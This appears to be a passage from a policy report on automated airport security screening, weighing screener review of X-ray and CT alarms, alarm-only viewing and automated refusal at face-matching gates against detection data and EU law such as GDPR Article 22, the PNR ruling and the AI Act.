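| Hit rate, electronics in trays | 0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 54% | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 85% |
| False alarm rate, electronics in trays | 0.09 × 0.13 + 0.91 × 0.09 = 9% | 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.09 = 17% |
| Hit rate, electronics in bags | 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 39% | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 80% |
| False alarm rate, electronics in bags | 0.09 × 0.08 + 0.91 × 0.03 = 3% | 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.03 = 12% |

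The 9% false alarm rate is the study's rounded figure. The machine gave 34 false alarms on the 336 images without a prohibited item, which is closer to 10%. Using 10% would raise both false alarm rates for referral by about one percentage point.

The derivation assumes that screeners would treat unmarked bags as they did in the experiment. They might do better under referral, because they would no longer spend time judging alarms, or worse, because they might come to rely on the machine to find explosives. Even if they found no unmarked bombs, the hit rate would still be 75%, above the 54% and 39% under on-screen resolution.

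Referral also affects whether passengers have to unpack their laptops. With referral and electronics left in bags, 80% of the bombs would reach the search table, compared with 54% when passengers took their devices out and screeners could cancel alarms. Huegli and colleagues recommend referral with electronics left in bags for machines that meet the European C2 standard. The false alarm rate would be 12% instead of 9%, but these rates are per image. A passenger who puts a laptop in its own tray adds an image, so the difference per passenger could be smaller.

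The additional searches need their own justification, because a screener would have cleared these bags, and such bags are less likely than other marked bags to contain a bomb. The earlier illustrative assumptions were one bomb in 10 million bags and a loss of $1 billion from a miss. If those hold and a search always finds the bomb, each additional search is worthwhile when it costs less than about $490 with electronics in bags, or $400 with electronics in trays. At three bombs per billion bags, the limits fall to about $15 and $12. A $5 bag check is below all of these limits, though not by a large margin at the lower base rate.

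Referral would help much less with bombs that screeners can see. In the 2025 experiment, where the bombs were not hidden in electronics, screeners who could cancel alarms found 90% to 93% of the bombs, so referral could have added at most ten percentage points. The large gains in the table are for bombs that are hard to recognise, but a competent attacker would presumably bring one of those.

All this evidence comes from one group of researchers. Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, is an author of the 2018 comparison and of the later screener experiments, according to CASRA's publication list. The experiments agree with one another, but a replication by a different team, with current CT scanners, would be more useful than another study from the same group.

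### Can a screener recognise explosive material?

The argument for sending every alarm to a search has three premises: a screener cannot identify explosive material from an X-ray image, she therefore cancels many true alarms, and the search that would replace her judgement takes little effort and shows when an alarm was false.

Point FWD gives the first premise as the reason many countries forbid on-screen resolution, stating that the human eye is incapable of distinguishing materials. That is a little too strong. In the laptop experiment, screeners cancelled false alarms far more often than true ones, which they could not have done by guessing. They probably used the shape of the marked object and what lay around it. These clues help with ordinary passengers, but an attacker can choose the shape and wrapping of an explosive far more easily than its density. The argument requires only the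 weaker premise that screeners can't judge material well enough to cancel alarms safely.

Three-dimensional images may not help much, since rotating a block shows its shape from more sides but not what it is made of. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 22* (2019) notes that nobody had yet investigated whether screeners can tell explosives from harmless organic material in CT images. Observations at airports that had introduced CT suggested that screeners still had the same difficulty.

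### Guns and knives are different

An alarm about an object's shape need not always lead to a search. When software marks an e-cigarette as a folded knife, the screener can see the same outline and has far more knowledge of everyday objects. Point FWD therefore proposes that screeners resolve weapon alarms on screen. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* similarly distinguishes guns and knives, which typically have a single, well-defined shape, from bombs built into consumer electronics, which can closely resemble the harmless device.

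Screeners can still misjudge a shape. One training image published by CASRA shows a gun and a pair of scissors from angles that make them hard to recognise. Another contains a switchblade that looks like a pen, and a screener who had cancelled a hundred alarms for real pens could easily cancel the alarm for the switchblade.

Huegli and colleagues would also send alarms for guns and knives to secondary search, provided the software has a very high hit rate and a low false alarm rate. Their experiments can't settle the disagreement, because the simulated software marked only possible explosives, so no participant could cancel a true alarm for a knife. An airport could find out by using covert tests to measure how often its screeners cancel true weapon alarms. On-screen resolution spares travellers many searches at little risk if screeners cancel one in 50 of these alarms, but it is hard to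 defend if they cancel one in five.

In the 2025 experiment, screeners missed more knives when the software had marked something harmless in the same bag, which is another reason to refer the bag for a search. Referral solves this problem only if the officer searches the whole bag. If the officer swabs the marked chocolate, gets a negative result and closes the bag, the missed knife will reach the aircraft. The screener should therefore finish examining the image after an alarm and tell the search officer about anything else she sees.

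### Would better machines or training make cancelling safe?

Most of the evidence that screeners cancel true alarms comes from experiments on simulated machines with false alarm rates of 5% to 20%. CT scanners are expected to have lower rates, so the exact percentages from these experiments may not apply to a new machine.

But most alarms would still be false. Suppose a CT scanner has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and that 1% of images contain a simulated explosive, as at airports that use threat image projection and covert tests. About 14% of alarms would then be true. For half of them to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

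CASRA recommends telling screeners to send every marked bag to search if fewer than half of the alarms are true. The 50% limit is hard to justify, because the case for searching is stronger when an alarm is more likely to be true. Screeners are also still unreliable at that limit. In the 2020 experiment, they followed only 48% of alarms from the machine whose alarms were true half the time.

A lower false alarm rate helps referral more directly than on-screen resolution, because it shortens the line at the search table at once, whereas screeners may or may not learn to trust the better machine. The 2020 experiment suggests that a less sensitive machine with referral could find more bare explosives than a more sensitive one whose alarms screeners can cancel. The more sensitive machine had a hit rate of 86%, but screeners ignored about half of its true alarms for bare explosives, which left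 about 43% detected. Even if screeners had found the 14% that the machine missed, the total would have been only 57%. The less sensitive machine had a hit rate of 60% and a quarter as many false alarms, so referral would have sent at least 60% of bare explosives to search. These figures assume that each machine marks bare explosives as often as explosives in general. The more sensitive machine with referral would detect the most, if the airport could search a fifth of all bags.

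Training is another alternative to referral. CASRA reports that computer-based training greatly improved detection in a study of 5,717 screeners from more than 70 airports. Most of the improvement came early, and after about 50 hours the training mainly maintained what screeners had learned. Where countries allow screeners to resolve alarms on screen, CASRA advises teaching them that some explosives are hard to tell from harmless organic material. If they cannot resolve an alarm, it advises sending the bag to search.

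That is sensible advice, but it doesn't add information that is missing from the image. A screener who followed the advice would rarely feel sure about a plain block of material and would send nearly every such alarm to search. Good training for on-screen resolution would therefore have nearly the same result as referral, but with more effort and less consistency between screeners.

### Can the search table cope?

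Whether a checkpoint can search every bag the machine flags depends on how many it flags. CASRA considers it impractical to send 20% of all bags to secondary search, but feasible to send 5% without additional staff. These limits draw on a 2015 computer simulation described in CASRA's *Science & Security March 2018* (2018). The researchers varied the machine's false alarm rate over 15 levels, along with the screeners' experience and the time a trace test takes. They simulated one hour of screening 200 times for each of 192 combinations, or 38,400 hours in total, which would have taken about six years at a real checkpoint.

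The simulation was more useful than multiplying the number of bags by the minutes per bag because it captured how a delay at one step in a lane can hold up the others. Its main weakness is that it assumes staff always follow the official procedure, but CASRA notes that they find quicker ways of doing things on the job.

The derived false alarm rates of 12% and 17% fall between the feasible level and the impractical one. In the earlier staffing example of a lane with 200 bags an hour, referral would send about 23 harmless bags an hour to the search table instead of seven if electronics stayed in bags. An airport with machines like these would probably need more search officers. It could recover some of the cost because passengers who leave their laptops packed get through the lane faster.

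A CT scanner with a false alarm rate below 5% would remove most of this problem if only explosives alarms led to searches. But if software for guns and knives also flagged 5% of harmless bags, independently of the explosives software, the two together would flag nearly 10%, not counting bags flagged by screeners. Huegli and colleagues expect that officers could search all these bags without extra staff. That is plausible if the combined rate stays near 5%, but not if each type of software flags 5%. This is a practical reason to let screeners cancel weapon alarms even where they may not cancel explosives alarms.

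### Could the mistake move to the search table?

If every alarm leads to a search, nearly all the bags that search officers open will be harmless. The cry-wolf effect could then shift from screeners to search officers, and an overloaded team could become careless, swab the wrong object or close a bag after a glance.

The derived figures imply that, with electronics in bags, referral would find more bombs than on-screen resolution unless the busier officers missed more than half of the bombs that reached them. With electronics in trays, the threshold is 37%. Both figures assume that under on-screen resolution, with fewer bags to search, officers find every bomb that reaches them. The margin is much smaller for bombs that screeners recognise well. If on-screen resolution already sends 93% of those to search, busier officers who missed more than 7% would cancel out the whole benefit of referral.

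Search officers also have better information than the image screener, and a trace detector's result does not depend on whether they expected a bomb. The National Academies similarly noted that when explosives detectors are arranged in series and the second machine resolves the first's alarms, the human decision at the first machine may not be critical. This holds only if the second check is done properly, so an airport that adopts referral should run covert tests through the search itself. A test that ends when the bag leaves the scanner would count a bomb as found even if the next officer handed the bag back.

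### Travellers whose bags set off an alarm every time

Referral burdens some travelers more than others. If someone flies 50 times a year with a dense medical food that always triggers the explosives software, officers would search her bag on all 50 trips. Under on-screen resolution, they would search it on about four, if screeners cancelled her alarms as often as they cancelled false alarms for packed bags in the laptop experiment. For harmless bags in general, the calculated number of searches over 50 trips rises from about two under on-screen resolution to about six under referral.

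An exemption for her would be dangerous, because an attacker could try to obtain one or copy what she carries. Putting the food in its own tray would reduce the burden on her, because an officer could swab it without unpacking her clothes. Airports could also tell the machine's manufacturer which belongings repeatedly cause false alarms, and the manufacturer may be able to train the software to distinguish some of them from explosives.

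These remedies work because the officer is searching a bag. A pat-down is more of a burden and harder to undo, so the evidence from cabin bags doesn't justify going straight to one after every body-scanner alarm. When a seam or a bunched-up shirt may have caused the alarm, the officer could let the traveler straighten her clothes and scan her again, then search only if the box still appears on the screen.

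## Should a machine let travellers through, or turn them away, with no human involved?

Automated clearance can be reasonable where tests show that the machine misses few threats and that a human check would add little. Automated refusal is much harder to defend, because sending the traveller to an officer instead gives nearly as much protection and does far less harm to honest people.

### Suitcases are already cleared this way

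Machines have cleared checked suitcases on their own for years. Explosives software examines each suitcase, and an operator sees the image only if the software raises an alarm. Passenger Terminal Today's *Smiths Detection launches automatic object recognition* (2023) calls this alarm-only viewing and predicts that certified software will make it possible for cabin bags too.

Machines already clear hold baggage alone, although a missed bomb there can also destroy the aircraft. Anyone who objects to machines ever clearing baggage alone must therefore object to this practice too. But it is only a partial precedent for cabin bags. Passengers can't reach a knife in the hold, so the check there is mainly for explosives, which scanners measure better than people can judge by eye. The check on cabin bags must also find guns and knives, which people recognise fairly well. The case for alarm-only viewing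 at the checkpoint depends on whether machines can detect prohibited items well enough to replace a person looking at the images.

### What European rules allow

In April 2023, the European Union allowed airports to let some bags through without a screener viewing their images. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires a screener to view every image from a conventional X-ray machine. If the scanner has explosives detection, the airport can instead use software to analyse the images for prohibited items, and can let a bag through unseen if there is no alarm.

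Under the regulation, a screener resolves alarms for guns, knives and similar items to her own satisfaction, but an explosives alarm requires another screening method. However, at scanners installed before July 2023 that run without prohibited-item software, the screener may resolve an explosives alarm herself if she can tell what the object is.

ECAC's list of 28 July 2026 still includes only two developers of prohibited-item software, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, both at Standard 1. National authorities can require more than Standard 1. Airports International reported that when the Netherlands approved the Smiths Detection software, the country's head of civil aviation security wrote that it had met Standard 1 and additional Dutch detection requirements.

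Automated clearance can also be partial. In *How to cope with increasing pax numbers with fewer screeners*, written before the rules were final, Smiths Detection expected the rules to combine the standards for explosives and prohibited items into different degrees of automation. It predicted that operators using upgraded conventional scanners would still have to view some of the images.

### What airports do

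Frankfurt has the largest announced rollout. Fraport's *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security*, a joint announcement by the airport's operator and the German Federal Police, confirms that software for detecting prohibited items now runs on more than 50 CT scanners across all terminals. The two organisations tested the software together for several months before certification. Security staff make the final decision about the items it detects. The announcement describes the software as an aid for staff who evaluate images but does not say whether they still view images that trigger no alarm.

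SeeTrue (2026) says that some airports already use its software with "Image on Alarm Only" procedures and have seen immediate gains in throughput. It doesn't name the airports or give figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

Singapore's Changi Airport has expressed interest in the same step. In *How AI can boost airport security* (2023), Grant quotes Alan Tan, who is responsible for aviation security there, as saying that operators take longer to analyse three-dimensional images, and that prohibited-item software could speed this up as it moves "from an assist mode to self-clearance". He gave no date. Amsterdam's Schiphol was at an earlier stage that year. According to Bielby, in *Pangiam completes exploratory assessment of AI baggage inspection project with Schiphol* (2023), the company Pangiam had completed an exploratory assessment of its software at a Dutch research institute, but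 a live trial still needed regulatory approval.

| Place or rule | Does a human see every image? |
|---|---|
| Checked baggage with alarm-only viewing | No, only those with an alarm |
| EU cabin bags, conventional X-ray | Yes |
| EU cabin bags, explosives detection plus prohibited-item software | The regulation does not require it |
| Frankfurt | Fraport does not say |
| Airports that SeeTrue does not name | No, according to the company |
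| Changi in 2023 | Apparently yes, with self-clearance as a future step |

### Gates that clear an identity

European rules already allow face-recognition gates to confirm a traveller's identity without an officer at the entrance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) allows a person to enter the secure part of an airport after biometric identification, and allows an electronic system that admits one person at a time to control the entrance in place of staff.

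Such a gate can be stricter than what it replaces. The same regulation requires only that a passenger's boarding card be valid at this point, whereas a crew member's card must also match its holder. A face-matching gate would stop many people with borrowed boarding cards whom a barcode reader would admit. If the gate replaces an officer who checks faces, it removes someone who might have noticed a false match but would also have delayed some honest travellers.

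The physical screening that follows a face-matching gate becomes less reassuring as airports automate it too. A traveller could pass the gate, walk through a body scanner that raised no alarm, and collect a bag whose image no screener had opened. Staff would be nearby throughout, but none would have made a decision about her. An airport that relies on the next check to catch an error should therefore test the whole sequence, including what happens when an impostor receives the lighter screening meant for someone else.

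### The case for clearing bags automatically

Software applies the same threshold throughout a night shift, unaffected by boredom or long queues. Billy Shallow of Airports Council International, the airports' trade association, told Grant that screeners have more than 100 prohibited items to look for. He would have software analyse the images and people resolve the alarms, which would free screeners from repetitive work.

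This could save screeners a lot of time. The earlier lane handles 200 bags an hour, and the software flags about 10% of them. A screener who needs ten seconds per image would spend about 33 minutes of each hour viewing them all. Viewing only the 20 flagged images would take ten minutes, even if these are harder and need 30 seconds each. A screener in a central image room could then serve several lanes.

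Whether this improves security depends on how the airport uses the time saved. Shallow assumes that screeners will spend it on flagged bags, but others in the industry expect to need fewer screeners. SeeTrue told Passenger Terminal Today that airports would eventually have "a lot fewer officers" on the floor, and Lufthansa Group (2023) asked the EU for a legal basis for more automation partly because security staff were scarce. Lower costs and shorter queues are benefits, but an airport that uses the saved time to cut staff cannot also use it for more careful searches.

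### What the second look is worth

A screener who views every image can catch a threat that the software missed. If she finds a share u of those threats, removing her multiplies the misses by

1 / (1 − u).

The experiments with professional screeners give three values of u for bombs. The simulated software had a hit rate of 75%, so it missed 25 bombs in every 100. The table assumes that every alarm leads to a search that finds the bomb.

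| Bombs in the experiment | Unmarked bombs that screeners found | Misses per 100 with a second look | Misses per 100 without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside electronics, in packed bags | 18% | 20.5 | 25 |
| Inside electronics, in trays | 40% | 15 | 25 |
| Not hidden in electronics | At least 60% | At most 10 | 25 |

Having screeners view every image helps least with the bombs that are hardest to recognise. It probably helps more with guns and knives, the items for which prohibited-item software is supposed to replace it. If the software found 90% of knives and screeners found half of the rest, having them view only the images that set off an alarm would double the misses from five to ten in every 100. The airport might still catch more knives than with screeners alone, if they would have found only 80%. Using the software and having screeners view every image catches the most, while limiting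 them to alarms saves staff time but loses part of that gain.

The figures for electronics in packed bags allow an estimate of what the second look costs. At $40 an hour, ten seconds of a screener's time costs about 11 cents. Screeners also flagged 3% of the unmarked harmless images, which adds 15 cents per image if a bag check costs $5, for a total of 26 cents. If one bag in 10 million contains a bomb and a miss costs $1 billion, the second look prevents about $5 in losses per image, far more than it costs. If only three bags in a billion contain a bomb, it prevents about 15 cents in losses per image, which is less than it costs.

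This estimate leaves out guns, knives and deterrence, all of which favour the second look. But it shows why people who agree about the technology can disagree about clearance. Nobody knows the base rate well enough to say whether the true value is above or below 26 cents.

### One flaw in every lane

A tired screener's mistake affects one lane, but a software update that makes the detector worse at recognising a certain kind of knife affects every scanner that receives it, which at an airport like Frankfurt could be more than 50. Average hit rates don't show this difference, because 50 screeners who each miss one knife in ten at random have the same average as software that always misses the same tenth. An attacker who discovered a consistent gap in the software could rely on it, but couldn't rely on a screener's lapse.

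Uniformity also has an advantage, since the manufacturer can fix the flaw everywhere with one update. But somebody has to notice the flaw first, and with alarm-only viewing, the screeners who might notice it never see the images the software clears. Threat image projection doesn't help much, because inserting a test image among the flagged ones tests the screener without revealing what the software missed.

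An airport could have screeners view a random sample of the images the software clears. Suppose one bag in 10,000 contains a forgotten pocket knife and the software normally finds 90% of them. In a million bags it would miss ten knives, and a 5% sample would contain half a knife on average. If a bad update cut the detection rate to 50%, the sample would contain two or three, and the screeners would miss some of those. A busy airport might need weeks to notice the drop. Sending 100 test knives through the lanes after each update would reveal it within a day or so.

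### Threats that nobody trained it on

A detector trained on labelled images can fail on an object unlike any of them. When Smiths Detection launched its software in 2023, the categories included firearms, knives, scissors, axes, grenades and ammunition, according to Passenger Terminal Today. These broad categories cover many prohibited items, but if a dangerous object falls outside them and contains no material that the explosives software recognises, it triggers no alarm and goes unseen by a screener who might have questioned what it was.

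Tan suggests training the software on harmless items as well, so that it flags whatever it cannot identify instead of letting it through. A person would check each unfamiliar object, and alarms would become less frequent as the list of known harmless items grew. This is a good idea for objects that are unfamiliar as a whole. It would do less against a threat inside a familiar object, because software that has learned to accept laptops could accept a laptop with a bomb in it. Alarms could also be frequent at first because people pack so many different things.

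Automatic clearance may also erode the skills of the staff the airport needs when the software fails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on people who supervise automated systems, with a focus on AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. They draw on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Screeners who view only flagged images would seldom see an ordinary bag. If the software failed on a holiday weekend, they would have to examine every image, possibly with fewer colleagues than before.

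Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and preserving their skills. An airport could do both by having each screener spend some hours a week viewing all the images in one lane, which would also provide the random sample. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from other kinds of work, so it is unclear how quickly bag screeners lose their skill.

### The best case for automated refusal

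None of the regulators, manufacturers or researchers quoted in this debate defends automated refusal at a checkpoint, so a case for it has to be built from arguments for automation in general. Under European rules, a human screener decides about a doubtful bag. If she cannot tell whether it contains a prohibited article, the bag must be rejected or screened again until she is satisfied.

If a face-matching gate stayed shut after a non-match and no officer could open it, it would apply the same rule to everyone. TSA's behaviour detection officers, by contrast, applied one checklist very differently from one another. Nobody at the checkpoint could bribe or threaten the gate, or persuade it to admit a friend, and it would feel no dislike for a traveller's accent or headscarf.

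The gate would also end the dishonest practice of having an officer approve almost every result, which gives the impression that a person has decided and lets the agency blame that officer when something goes wrong. Without the officer, the people who bought the system and set its threshold would have to answer for its mistakes. Donald Zoufal, a security consultant, offers some support on prejudice. He told Grant that people and algorithms are both biased, but that he can calculate the machine's error rate and guesses it is often lower. He was talking about identity checks in general and did not propose removing the officer.

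Accuracy may be the most persuasive argument for letting the machine decide alone. Experiments with reviewers suggest that officers let through impostors whom the software has flagged. If they do, taking away their power to overrule the software would stop more impostors.

### What refusal adds to a further check

That last argument is correct, but the gain is small. Suppose ten travellers in a million are impostors, and the software fails to match 99% of them and 1% of honest travellers. The gate stops 9.9 impostors and about 10,000 honest people. If an officer then checks everyone the gate stopped, and wrongly accepts 14% of the impostors, as the passport officers did, the officer still catches 8.5 of them. Refusing everyone the gate stopped would keep out 1.4 more impostors, but would also turn away the 10,000 honest people.

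| Response to a non-match, per million travellers | Impostors stopped | Honest travellers turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Send the traveller to an officer | 8.5 | Close to 0, if the officer can check other documents |
| Keep the gate shut | 9.9 | About 10,000 |

For each additional impostor stopped, therefore, about 7,200 honest travellers miss their flight. A better matcher helps but doesn't change the comparison much. With a false non-match rate of 0.1%, about 720 honest travellers would still miss their flight for each additional impostor stopped. An agency worried about those impostors could select officers who are good at comparing faces, or ask for a second document, and still let nearly all the honest travellers through.

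A machine also should not turn travellers away on the basis of a bag or body scan alone. An alarm with a low positive predictive value can justify a brief search, but if the machine refuses the traveller outright, she misses her flight before she can prove the mistake. If officers search her and find a gun, they can stop her because of the gun, without relying on the machine's decision.

A gate also can use only the information it was built to use. A traveller may have bandages on her face after surgery, or a new surname that appears on her passport but not in the booking. Designers can plan for the common cases, but others will keep arising. An officer can ask about a situation that no designer foresaw and understand the answer.

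Travellers who are turned away also need to know why, because the reason determines whether they should fetch another document, rebook or find a lawyer. A screen could display a reason, but travellers could not use it to explain why the reason is wrong and get the decision changed. When Ibrahim was stopped in San Francisco, the airline's clerk could neither explain the listing nor correct it. Fully automated refusal would put every wrongly refused traveller in the same position at the moment when a correction would help most.

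The arguments that automation is fairer and more honest also need qualifying. A single threshold for everyone can still burden some groups more than others, and a traveller whom the software fails to recognise today may be rejected again next week, whereas another officer might have let her through. Removing the officer's discretion prevents bribery at the gate, but the people who control the lists, the stored photographs and the threshold could still be bribed. There are fewer of them to supervise, though a corrupt change by one of them could affect every gate. An airport can reduce bribery and keep the override if it records each use and requires a second officer for unusual ones.

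An agency that can shift blame onto an officer can also shift it onto a machine. It becomes accountable only when it has to publish its error rates, explain individual decisions and compensate people, which it could do with an officer still at the desk.

Automatic refusal works better where the machine checks a simple fact and is almost always right. A gate that rejects boarding cards for yesterday's flights makes few mistakes, because many people hold the wrong card and the date is easy to read. It may still wrongly reject a passenger whose flight was delayed overnight, but a staffed desk beside the gate solves that problem cheaply.

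### When a useless override is a reason to withdraw the system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit decisions made solely by a machine, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green's conclusion does not support removing airport officers, even if they almost never correct a machine.

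Green argues that people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them. The policies also make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can admit that an algorithm makes serious mistakes and still adopt it, on the grounds that a person will catch them. If the person doesn't, the policy has falsely reassured the public, and the blame tends to fall on front-line staff instead of the officials who chose the tool.

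He proposes that, before deployment, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show with evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval through a democratic process.

When a human override exists only in name, the remedy may be to remove the override or to withdraw the machine. For explosives alarms on cabin bags, the evidence supports taking away the screener's power to cancel. The airport should withdraw iBorderCtrl, the European lie-detection system. If officers simply accepted its answers, removing the officers would save money and leave the results the same. But those results were never good enough to act on, and the system seemed tolerable only because a human was supposed to check them.

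If an airport would accept the machine's results without human review, it may be able to drop the override. Otherwise, it needs evidence that reviewers correct enough errors to justify running the system.

Green's standard could be too strict if regulators applied it only to software. Human screeners also miss threats, and requiring proof for the new system but not the old one could keep the worse of the two in use. An airport can compare alarm-only viewing fairly with current practice by running the software in the background while screeners continue to view every image without seeing its results. The airport would record each threat that screeners find in a bag the software would have cleared, and use covert test items to identify what both miss. Such a trial adds no risk and measures how much protection would be lost if screeners viewed only the images that triggered an alarm.

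Public review is harder in airport security because authorities keep hit rates secret. They could still publish the trial's design and the number of test items, and let independent reviewers with security clearance examine the rest. ECAC's testing meets part of Green's demand, but without published error rates, travellers must trust that Standard 1 is strict enough to replace a person.

### What companies mean by a human in the loop

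Companies that sell this software often promise that people will stay involved. In International Security Journal's *Exploring AI and human oversight in security screening*, Igor Kudryashov, chief executive of Quantum Detection, says that screening "should not become fully autonomous and it does not need to." He wants machines to do the first analysis and people to keep authority over alarms and further searches. Tan also expects that airports will still need operators to deal with emerging threats and resolve alarms on the spot.

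These statements are compatible with automated clearance, even though they sound like a rejection of it. If the machine's first analysis determines which images a person sees, people can have full authority over every alarm but play no part in clearing the other bags. SeeTrue's announcement describes both alerts displayed for an operator to review and procedures in which the operator sees only images with an alarm. Smiths Detection says openly that its software lets operators bypass routine image review.

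Kudryashov also says that regulators and customers are far more comfortable with AI that supports trained staff than with AI that replaces them. That is probably true, but this comfort worries Green because it makes a system easier to sell whether or not the staff correct its errors. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, writing that the presence of an overseer "does not entail reliable oversight". A buyer who is told that a human remains in the loop should ask what share of the images that person will see and how many of the machine's misses people caught in tests.

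## What does the law require of automated screening decisions?

A company's promise to keep a human in the loop is not binding unless a law or regulator requires it. European law restricts automated decisions to turn people away, but it mostly allows automated decisions to send a bag for a search or let a traveller through. In the United States, travellers depend mainly on policies that the agencies wrote and can change.

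### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts certain automated decisions. In the version that the EU's highest court applied in 2023, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision if it is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them to a similarly significant degree. The court treats the article as a prohibition, so an airport would have to obey it even if no traveller objected.

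There are three exceptions. A machine may decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person explicitly consents. In each case, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Face matching is further limited because it uses biometric data to identify people. It requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a ticket contract alone would not allow an airline to let a face matcher refuse passengers.

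The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, makes it harder for agencies to avoid Article 22 by putting an officer next to the machine. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman whose loan application had failed asked what information SCHUFA held about her. The company gave her the score and a broad description of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

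The court disagreed. The German judges had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. Since the bank drew "strongly" on the score, the court held that calculating it was itself an automated decision, even though the bank made the final one. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the woman could not have got an explanation of the calculation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank would not have been able to.

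### A failed face match and a flagged bag

Suppose the woman from Houston is flying home from Europe and a face-matching gate does not recognise her. If an officer beside the gate checks her passport and lets her through, she loses a few minutes. That is probably not a significant effect, so Article 22 would not apply. If there is no officer and she misses her flight, the effect is much easier to call significant, and the airport would need one of the exceptions. It could hardly rely on her consent if the gate was the only way to her flight.

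The SCHUFA judgment matters when an officer nearly always follows the machine. If 1,000 travellers fail to match and the officer clears 990 of them, the software has not determined the outcome. If the officer turns 950 away without checking anything else, the officer's role resembles the bank's. The court gave no percentage at which a score becomes a decision, and its reasoning relied partly on the gap between two separate organisations, so it is uncertain how far the judgment extends to an agency that both runs the software and employs the officer. But it gives a traveller a good argument that Article 22 still covers a refusal that an officer could nominally override.

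The article offers little protection against a mistaken clearance, because the passengers whom it endangers are not the people the decision was about.

Article 22 is also unlikely to apply to a bag alarm. If the software flags a block of cheese, it has measured the cheese's density, which reveals almost nothing about the passenger, and the scan may not count as personal data unless the airport links it to her. Even if it does, a short search is unlikely to affect her significantly. Article 22 therefore does not prevent an airport from searching every bag that the machine flags. It could become relevant if the alarm automatically cancelled her boarding pass.

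When police or other authorities process data to prevent or investigate crime, EU Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR. It prohibits automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Which law applies depends on who processes the data and why, so two cameras in the same hall can be subject to different laws. A face matcher that an airport company uses to check boarding passes would normally come under the GDPR, while a police search for wanted people would come under the directive.

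### A person must review every match in passenger records

European law is stricter about software that searches airline bookings. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send each country's passenger information unit the passenger name record (PNR), which includes a traveller's itinerary and contact, payment and baggage details. The unit's software compares the records with databases and with criteria that officials set in advance, to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

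The CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) upheld this system but interpreted it narrowly. A member of the unit's staff must individually review every automated match, and may pass it on only if there are grounds for reasonable suspicion. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. They may not base a decision that significantly affects a traveller on the automated match alone.

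The court had figures to support this. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that the software was wrong about at least five of every six people it identified. Being right about at most one person in six is a low rate for an accusation of serious crime. It is still far better than the rate for the scanner in the earlier example, partly because the system looks for many kinds of criminal and compares travellers with lists of people the authorities already want. A "correct" match here is only one that reviewers upheld, which doesn't mean that the traveller was guilty.

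The judgment also requires countries to make reviews useful by giving reviewers adequate staff and resources, setting clear criteria for them, and keeping records so that others can check their work. Officials must look for circumstances that count in a traveller's favour as well as against her, and revise the criteria regularly to reduce false positives. These duties come closer to making a real override possible than a rule that only requires someone to approve the result.

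The court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review, because the directive requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". The court also feared that nobody would understand why the software had flagged someone, which would make the reviewer's work pointless and a legal challenge very difficult.

The scope of this limit is open to argument. If engineers train a model on old records, then freeze and test it before use, the model does not change its own criteria. But it can be just as hard to explain, so the court's second reason may still count against it. The ruling does not affect software that recognises knives in a scan, because that software does not process booking records.

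A traveller must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and software work to decide whether to go to court, even if the authorities do not show her the criteria during the administrative procedure. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court treats false positives as a possible reason to find a system disproportionate but sets no numerical limit on them.

### What the AI Act means by human oversight

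The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires human oversight of those classed as high-risk. The supplier must design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, stop it, disregard or reverse a result, and remain aware of automation bias.

This is a duty to make correction possible. It does not require a person to examine each result, or the supplier to show that overseers catch a certain share of errors. The law requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A screen with a working cancel button and a good manual could meet much of the article's requirements, even if officers using it corrected very little.

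A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. For example, a camera might search the faces in a departure hall for people on a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act may prohibit the police from searching live images of a public space in this way. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the ban applies only when all of its conditions are met, and that other remote identification is generally high-risk.

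A second reviewer should prevent some mistakes. In the 2026 experiment with lookalikes, untrained volunteers wrongly accepted 21% of the false matches that remained at strict thresholds. If two such reviewers made independent errors, both would accept about 4%. In practice, the closest lookalikes would fool both, so the combined rate would be between 4% and 21%.

According to the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the person operating the system can be one of the two people who must confirm a result, and logging both confirmations automatically can be enough. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities in these fields are the most likely users of watchlist cameras at airports.

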